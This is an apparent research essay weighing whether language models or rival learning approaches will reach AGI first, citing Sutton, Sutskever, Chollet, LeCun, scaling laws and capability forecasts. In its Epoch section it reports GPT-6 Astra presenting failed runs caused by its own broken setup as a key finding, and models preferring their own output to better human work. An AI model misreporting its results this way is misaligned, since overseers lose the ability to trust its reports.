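z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the situation and x(s) is the feature, which is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is the agent's current estimate of how much the feature adds to the value, and w̄ is one of the highest values that w takes. Suppose V and w are still 0, w̄ is 1 and γ is 0.99. A ten-step detour with no penalties is worth 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91, while a six-step shortcut that starts with four penalties is worth about −3. The agent therefore learns the detour, which is also the first part of the best route to the goal. Planning found the best route much faster with the detour as an option than with single steps alone, but adding the shortcut instead made planning slower.

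This demonstrates the idea clearly, but the researchers did some of the hardest work themselves by choosing the hallway as the feature and giving the planner accurate models. They also ran the steps one after another, while OaK needs them to run at the same time. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 talk, Sutton considers some parts of OaK done, thinks others depend on better continual learning in deep networks, and had many ideas but no specific proposal for some.

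Deep networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Sutton says this is "totally curable" if each weight learns at its own speed and the network keeps getting fresh random units, and he hopes to show it within a couple of years. He seems to have changed his view of how much is missing. In 2025, he and Silver wrote that existing technology was a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, when he launched the lab in 2026 he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The later statement fits the state of OaK better.

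### Language models that learn from consequences

The obvious reply to Sutton is that language models already learn from experience, through RLVR. Silver and Sutton cite reasoning models trained this way as a sign that the new era may have begun. When Patel asked why this kind of training couldn't extend to other areas, Sutton said that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and the consequences of each step can be computed, whereas people and machines have to learn how the physical world behaves.

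This distinction is reasonable, because a proof checker is as perfect a simulator as the rules of chess. So the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't refute Sutton, but they show that a system can start from human text and go well beyond what people knew, at least where results are easy to check. Learning from slow and messy consequences, such as a shop's sales over a year, would be a harder test for language models. Practice with simulated users, as in K2-Horizon's training, is a small step toward that, though Sutton would say that a simulated user is much simpler than a real one.

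Another reply is that pretraining makes exploration practical. A learner that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If an untrained model chose at random among 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a thousand tries gets some reward, which reinforcement learning can use to improve it. AlphaZero could learn without pretraining because it always had an opponent at its own level, but an untrained agent that has to start a company has no such opponent.

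Patel suggested this to Sutton, calling pretraining a good "prior", or starting point. Sutton first objected in principle, saying that nothing can count as prior knowledge without a truth to check it against. That doesn't answer RLVR, where the checker supplies the truth. He also objected on practical grounds, agreeing that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but saying that it always has been, because researchers get attached to it and then lose to people with more scalable methods. In 2026 he said again that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed accepted any amount of pretraining, provided that the model keeps learning afterwards.

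Javed also thinks their algorithms could work in language models, although a company would have to train a new model from scratch because the network must also learn how to learn. He doubts the big companies will try, since performance would get worse before it got better and they have products to protect. If one did, and the resulting model became AGI mainly through what it had learned from human text, Sutton's ideas would have helped language models reach AGI first.

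Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel gave the example of Arctic hunters, who have to copy their elders because they can't work out for themselves how to catch a seal and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. A baby, for instance, has to learn to move without anyone showing it which muscles to use. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the interview in an essay. He wrote that animals don't start from nothing either, since a zebra can run soon after birth, and he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Sutton could answer that the zebra's inherited abilities were selected because they helped its ancestors survive, while pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, but an agent can use a good starting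 point from either source.

Sutton's complaint that a language model's weights never change after release is mostly right. Javed mentioned that the coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from many users, though this doesn't let one user teach the model something specific. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical review of the interview, points out that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't.

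### No neuroscience required

Sutton and Byrnes want much the same kind of machine, one that learns all the time, uses temporal-difference learning, builds its own model of the world and plans with it. Both think there is a limit to what imitation can achieve, admire AlphaZero, and expect the hardware to be modest. Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, and Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years.

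Byrnes and Sutton disagree about what is special in human intelligence. Byrnes bases his argument on humans having invented farming and science. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. They also expect learning to happen at different speeds. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could train to adult level in perhaps two weeks. Silver and Sutton write that when an agent has to learn from physical experience, the time it takes to act and see the results may slow AI's self-improvement, as with trials of a new drug. If Silver and Sutton are right, a system that learns everything for itself could take years to reach adult level, even if its developers could copy it afterwards, and systems that start from text would have a large head start.

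Silver is now trying this approach at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Its news in June and September 2026 covered computing power and hiring rather than technical results that would show whether those methods work outside games.

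Neither Silver nor Sutton is relying on new findings from neuroscience. Sutton draws inspiration from animal learning but does not treat it as a constraint, and temporal-difference learning, which came before the dopamine findings, is a good precedent. If OaK turned out to work in much the same way as the brain, brain-like AGI could arrive before neuroscientists understood the cortex.

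## What leading researchers say is missing from scaling

Byrnes and Sutton made their names outside language models, but some people who developed the methods behind these models, or who run companies that build them, have also said that scaling won't be enough. Scaling means improving a model by adding computation, data and parameters while keeping broadly the same method. People often quote these statements together as if they were one prediction, but they have very different implications for which kind of AGI comes first.

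The best-known figure comes from a March 2025 report by a panel on the future of AI research, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents to the report's survey, about two-thirds of whom were academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Respondents could interpret the question in different ways. Reasoning models trained with RLVR had been commercially available for about six months, and respondents could count them as a current approach or as something new. The question also set no date and didn't ask which approach would succeed instead. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI once they have better memory could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks companies should abandon language models altogether.

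### A language model plus one or two ideas

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and better long-term planning. He was sure that large foundation models, which include language models and similar models of images and video, would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be the only one.

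Hassabis can therefore doubt that scaling is enough and still expect language-model-based AGI to come first. If DeepMind gave its Gemini models a lasting memory, most of their abilities would still come from pretraining. A deeper change would be harder to classify. Hassabis named AlphaZero and related systems as DeepMind's best past work on continual learning, and he hopes to combine such methods with foundation models. He conceded that games are much easier than the real world.

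In January 2026, Hassabis leaned towards thinking that one or two big ideas were still missing. Later that year he put the chance at roughly 50%, Transformer reports. His forecast dates for AGI have changed much more than this view. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), gives the last three forecasts in this table. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) also reports the latest one.

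| When Hassabis spoke | Time until AGI | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within 5 years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years, give or take a year | About 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The latest date in Hassabis's AGI forecast is now earlier than the earliest date he gave in January. There is little public evidence to support such a large change. 澎湃新闻 links it partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, which was still preparing for its first human trial. Better drug design would be weak evidence that an AI can keep learning on a job. He may also have changed his definition of AGI. In January it required physical skills as well as every human cognitive ability, but the October reports mention only the cognitive abilities.

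He also said in January that AI was nowhere near inventing something like general relativity, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems it solved. He wants a system that can come up with breakthrough conjectures itself, not just solve problems that other people have posed.

Andrej Karpathy gave a later date in October 2025, although he expected today's methods to remain in use. He told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that agents weren't intelligent enough to replace an employee or an intern, couldn't use computers well and had no continual learning. He compared a person's day to a context window. During sleep, some of the day's experience seems to pass into the brain's weights, and language models have no such stage. As one remedy, he suggested giving each user a small set of extra weights that could be trained without changing the rest of the model.

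He also thought language models might memorize too much. In his view, pretraining teaches a model both facts and ways of solving problems, and the facts lead it to fall back on what is common on the internet. He wanted researchers to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

Karpathy called these problems difficult but "tractable". His estimate of a decade was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He guessed that AI would still be a giant neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. He was therefore forecasting slow progress towards something quite like a language model.

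He doubted faster forecasts because coding agents had been little help with a project he had just finished, a small, complete imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. He had written his own routine to keep eight graphics chips in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that models were bad at writing code nobody had written before, which they would need to do to automate AI research.

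Seven months later, Karpathy joined Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He wrote that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" (Fortune, 2026). He may still think AGI is a decade away, but he would hardly have taken this job if he still thought models were useless for new research code, so at least one of his reasons for a long timeline has probably weakened.

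### Learning more from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever thinks something deeper is missing. He co-founded OpenAI, helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared data to fossil fuel. He mentioned agents, synthetic data and using more computation when a model answers as possible next steps.

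Sutskever was right about where companies would look for improvements, but pretraining hasn't ended. K2-Horizon's developers still relied on it in 2026, adding synthetic text to human-written text. In November 2025, Sutskever acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

In that November interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. Companies collect every programming problem they can find, generate more and train on all of them, so a high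 contest score is weak evidence of ability in other work.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, and that people therefore need less practice at them. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are as recent in evolutionary terms as Byrnes's examples of farming and science. Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method. This is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as tracking objects and navigating.

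Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, value functions, in detail. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, the V of temporal-difference learning, it could detect after a thousand steps that an idea isn't working and learn to avoid it next time. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he said that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly, so it isn't the main thing he thinks is missing. He has opinions about what the main thing is, but said that circumstances make them hard to discuss. As with Byrnes, readers have to judge his conclusion without the most important part of the argument.

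Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". A few days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The clarification has held up better than the original remark, since progress has not petered out, but it is also harder to refute. He expects companies to earn enormous revenue even from an approach that has stalled, so commercial success wouldn't count against him. Evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar skill with about as little practice as a person needs would count against him.

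He aims to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can learn any job after it is deployed. This sounds closer to brain-like AGI than to a language model. But if his secret method is a better way of training a large network on human text, the result could still be language-model-based AGI.

François Chollet also thinks learning from few examples is the main problem, and he has been more open about his solution. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each show a few colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet thinks a system should do this by searching for a short program that reproduces all the examples, using a neural network to guide which pieces of code it tries.

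The network matters because the number of possible programs grows quickly with program length. With 100 building blocks, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. If a network narrows the choice to five likely blocks at each step, only 5⁵, or 3,125, remain, and a computer can test each one against the examples. A program that fits three examples may still be the wrong rule, but the search doesn't require thousands of similar puzzles to learn from.

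In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years by starting a trend towards secrecy and drawing attention away from other research. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited the remark that October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Nobody can test the claim without knowing how the other research would have gone.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC puzzles, where earlier language models had done very badly. Chollet, who had doubted language models, accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He suggested that o3 was in effect searching over programs, written as chains of reasoning in ordinary words. If he was right, further training had given a language model at least a crude form of what he had said was missing. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time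 to AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He thinks AI needs to plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms. He and his colleagues have designed one, called JEPA, to learn from sights and sounds as well as words.

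At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within three to five years, nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. Language models have become more central in the almost two years since, but the five years don't end until January 2030.

He has also argued since 2023 that language models have a basic mathematical flaw. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others, and that there is no way back. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

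(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.001 and errors are independent, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. On these assumptions, a model with a low error rate per token would still almost never complete a long task without a mistake.

The calculation is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake is often false. A person who gets one word in a thousand wrong can still write a good book, because they reread it. Patel told Karpathy that models seem most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake and back up. If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong but finds and repairs 99% of its mistakes, only one token in 100,000 stays wrong, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time.

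This doesn't remove the problem entirely. With the same rate of repair, an answer of a million tokens would again be correct only about 0.005% of the time, so the model can write an answer 100 times as long before its accuracy falls that low. If every extra check independently caught 90% of the remaining mistakes, one more check would allow an answer ten times as long at about the same risk.

A model that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. Sutskever described a coding model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. An outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can break this cycle. LeCun's argument is therefore weakest for mathematics and code, and stronger for long tasks where mistakes aren't discovered until much later.

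Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to recover from mistakes. Karpathy complained to Patel that it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, but those steps also include the ones that got the model back on track.

LeCun could reply that e only ever meant the chance of a mistake the model can't recover from. The formula would then hold by definition, but it wouldn't show that language models are doomed unless someone measured e and found it too high. If e were one in ten million, even a million-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. Agents can work on software for days, which suggests that lasting mistakes on such tasks are much rarer than one token in a thousand.

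### What each forecaster has at stake

Nearly all of these people would profit if others believed them. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview, and LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. Investors would have little reason to fund either company if they thought scaling was enough. Chollet co-founded a startup, Ndea, to work on program search. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money, Transformer reports.

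Companies that sell language models have the opposite incentive. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that the industry was overstating what its agents could do, perhaps to raise funds, and he now works for a company that sells them. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term, and agreed that it was reasonable to ask why a company would pursue advertising if AGI was near. He also presented DeepMind's large research staff as an advantage, because it can scale existing methods and look for new ones at the same time. His forecast that AGI needs foundation models and perhaps one or two new ideas suits Google's commercial interests.

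Because of these interests, statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight. The best example is Chollet's response to o3. He credited a language model with a real advance on his own test when he was about to launch a company based on a different approach. The interests don't show that anyone is insincere, since people also start or join companies because of what they already believe.

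## The case that language models will reach AGI first

Someone can accept much of what Byrnes, Sutton and Sutskever believe about human learning and still expect the first AGI to be a language model. A better learning algorithm would produce AGI first only if somebody found it, built a working system and brought it up to human level before language models got there. Language models are already close to that level on many measures and are improving faster than most forecasters expected, while no rival can do more than a small part of the same work. If language models need only a few more years, a rival would have to go through its entire development in that time.

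The argument therefore depends on how long language models will take to reach AGI. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone discovers the key idea for a rival, which then takes two more years to reach AGI. If language models take three years, the discovery has to come in the first year for the rival to arrive first, which has a probability of about 5%. If language models take ten years, the discovery can come in any of the first eight, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. So how soon language models reach AGI matters even to people who are sure that a better algorithm exists, unless they think language models will never reach AGI.

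The visible rivals seem to be far behind. An agent can spend only a few minutes in the worlds generated by Google's world model Genie 3, and can do little more there than walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, about seven and a half years before GPT-6 Astra, so at the same pace world models would reach Astra's level around 2034. They could move faster, because their developers have bigger computers than OpenAI had in 2019 and can copy what worked for language models. But the best training data would be first-person video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

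The current state of the field is good evidence against a rival approach that develops gradually and in public, but much weaker evidence against the kind Byrnes expects, which would look irrelevant until near the end of its development.

### What scaling laws predict

Much of the early confidence in language models came from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

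L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the average error per token. The error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can always guess what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

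Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula attributes 0.083 of extra error to its size and 0.163 to its data, bringing its predicted loss to about 1.94. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would need about 100 times the computation, and its loss would be about 1.81. The typical probability it assigns to the right token would be about 16%, up from Chinchilla's 14%.

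The curve is smooth, so a company can predict fairly well what error a bigger training run will reach. But no value of L marks the start of AGI. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and the probability a model assigns to the right step rises from 0.1% to 90%. That change might turn a useless research assistant into a very good one, but it lowers the average loss by only about 0.0007. Memorizing more names and dates can lower the loss much more.

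The formula also describes only pretraining, so it leaves out whatever RLVR and a better harness add. A version of Sutskever's worry that there is only one internet follows from the formula, since even an infinitely large model would have had a loss of about 1.85 if D had stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens. The case for language models now depends more on direct measurements of what they can do.

### How close the measurements are

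The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, about two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which held the previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take about four months. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

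No score on the index counts as AGI, and a single number doesn't show how much a model's abilities vary. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 got 167. A combined score also can't show a weakness that no benchmark in the index tests for, which is Byrnes's point about chess engines.

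The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in 23 fields. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Nearly half of the failures were below professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

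That is a sixteenfold increase in about a year, though the agent still does worse than the freelancer on most projects. Projects with a fixed brief also can't measure whether a worker would improve over a year with the same client.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task can be before AI starts to fail at it. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people three hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

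Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The horizon has also been doubling faster. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

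The 80% horizon would have to double nearly six more times to grow from three hours to a working month of about 167 hours. It would reach a month around May 2028 if it doubled every 4.25 months, or around August 2029 if it doubled every 210 days, as it has historically. If a one-month horizon were enough for AGI, either date would leave a rival approach very little time.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons should speed up, and that forecasts differ hugely as a result. Long horizons are also hard to measure, because METR needs tasks that take people that long. People complete a month-long project partly by learning from the first week, and a collection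 of shorter tasks can't test that.

### Forecasts that extend the trend

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher bar than AGI, so AGI could come earlier.

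In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The group then made forecasts in several ways.

| What the forecast uses | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
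| The speed-up that people report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI software | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the November speed-up | February 2027 |

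To forecast from reported speed-ups, the forecasters subtract 1 from today's speed-up, because a useless tool would leave people working at 1 times their normal speed. They then assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI made people 1.5 times as fast today, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. The forecasters extend the trend until the speed-up is large enough to count as full automation.

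The forecasts from research taste, reported speed-ups, automation levels and the Epoch index all extend measurements of today's language models. They assume that the paradigm won't change and that language models have no permanent weakness that would stop them short of AGI. Davidson's model and the group's full model include AI speeding up the research, but they treat progress in algorithms as continuous, with no point where it stops until someone finds a different way of learning. Davidson's date also assumes that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

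The agreement in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share this assumption and most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR thought Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer at less than 4%. They take this as a sign that their model was wrong, but they don't yet know why. I would put more weight on the direction of the change than on any of the months in the table.

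There is good reason not to dismiss such early dates. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of past predictions, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
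| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took 6 to 18 months. AI researchers did especially badly on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

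Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was not far off. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as it had forecast. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

In 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at answering time and better agent scaffolding would all keep working through 2028. These are all ways to improve language models, so his forecast also assumed no change of paradigm. It has held up so far, but the biggest forecasting misses were on tests whose answers a computer can check. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who thinks language models excel at tests but lack something else could have predicted both results.

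### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

The best evidence against the case for language models comes from Epoch, which also runs the index. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks drawn from their own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standard they use for each other's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

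In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since models may earn their points on the easier parts. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A junior researcher could easily choose a bad setting, but mistaking a broken setup for a discovery is much worse, because someone else then has to check everything.

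Newer models did no better at meeting the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AI to check AI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch index, so the index misses something that matters a lot at work.

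These are close to the weaknesses that Sutskever and Byrnes describe, but it is hard to tell from one organization's tasks whether the weaknesses are permanent. Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between versions, though the two rounds may not be comparable. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If the staff keep removing tasks that AI can do, AI will keep failing the remaining ones, however much it improves, until it can do them all.

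The comparison with employees is also a bit unfair to the model, because employees have had time to learn what Epoch wants and the model gets only some examples. A new employee might fail in the first week too but, unlike the model, would probably be fine by the third month.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz thinks it isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is better on long or difficult tasks. This would be expected if older models already handled everyday requests well enough.

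### Gradual progress without a bet on language models

In his 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to it, or at least to fully automated AI research. He said he hadn't thought this number through, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He put the chance that people reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models at only about 30%. He expects progress to stay fairly gradual whether or not language models lead all the way to AGI.

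His main reasons, that progress depends heavily on computing power and that crude versions come first, would mostly apply to a new paradigm too. He estimated about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a breakthrough will cause a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

Progress up to then fitted this view. There had been reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. Companies scaled up reinforcement learning enormously and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. But Greenblatt found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before on METR's measure, with no very large jumps.

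He also counted the huge investment in AI as about 2-to-1 evidence against the view that AI will be unimpressive until shortly before it is superintelligent. This is a small update, which would lower someone's confidence in that view from 90% to about 82%.

Greenblatt expects a rival to language models to be visible for some time before it wins, first as a crude and expensive system that does a few things better than they do. No current rival has reached that stage, which favors language models if AGI is two or three years away but matters much less if it is ten years away. One commenter suggested that Greenblatt use 2030 or 2032 instead of 2035, because by then growth in computing power will have to slow and new training text will be running out. The commenter thought that if language models haven't automated AI research by then, it would be strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm.

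## Whether a trained language model can master new concepts

A language model that can't master ideas missing from its training data might fall short of AGI, however high its benchmark scores. Because its weights are fixed after release, it would have to learn those ideas in context. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that in-context learning has a low limit, and that imitating people who learn can't raise it. Readers disputed this at length in the comments, and the main exchange ended without agreement.

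### Imitating a learner that keeps improving

Byrnes starts with systems that clearly learn, such as AlphaZero, the human brain, and a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games. Each permanently changes its weights and gets better the longer it runs. He thinks discussions of language models often reduce continual learning to not losing track of information, which longer contexts or better notes might fix. But no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

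Byrnes doubts that a language model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating something that is learning. He imagines a transformer that watches the Atari program improve from random play over a million steps and learns to predict the program's next move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing. The Atari program would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, but he thinks the transformer would never play much better than what it had watched.

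The Atari program would change its weights many times over those 10 million moves, each change building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce their combined effect in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes its input. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible algorithm until it found the Atari program's own, but a transformer can only represent what its layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, with code that changes the weights. In the comments, he adds that he thinks RLVR can't put a large learning algorithm inside a frozen network either.

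He accepts a limited version of the idea. Earlier research found that a network can imitate a few weight updates in its activations, so a future model might reproduce what people learn in one minute.

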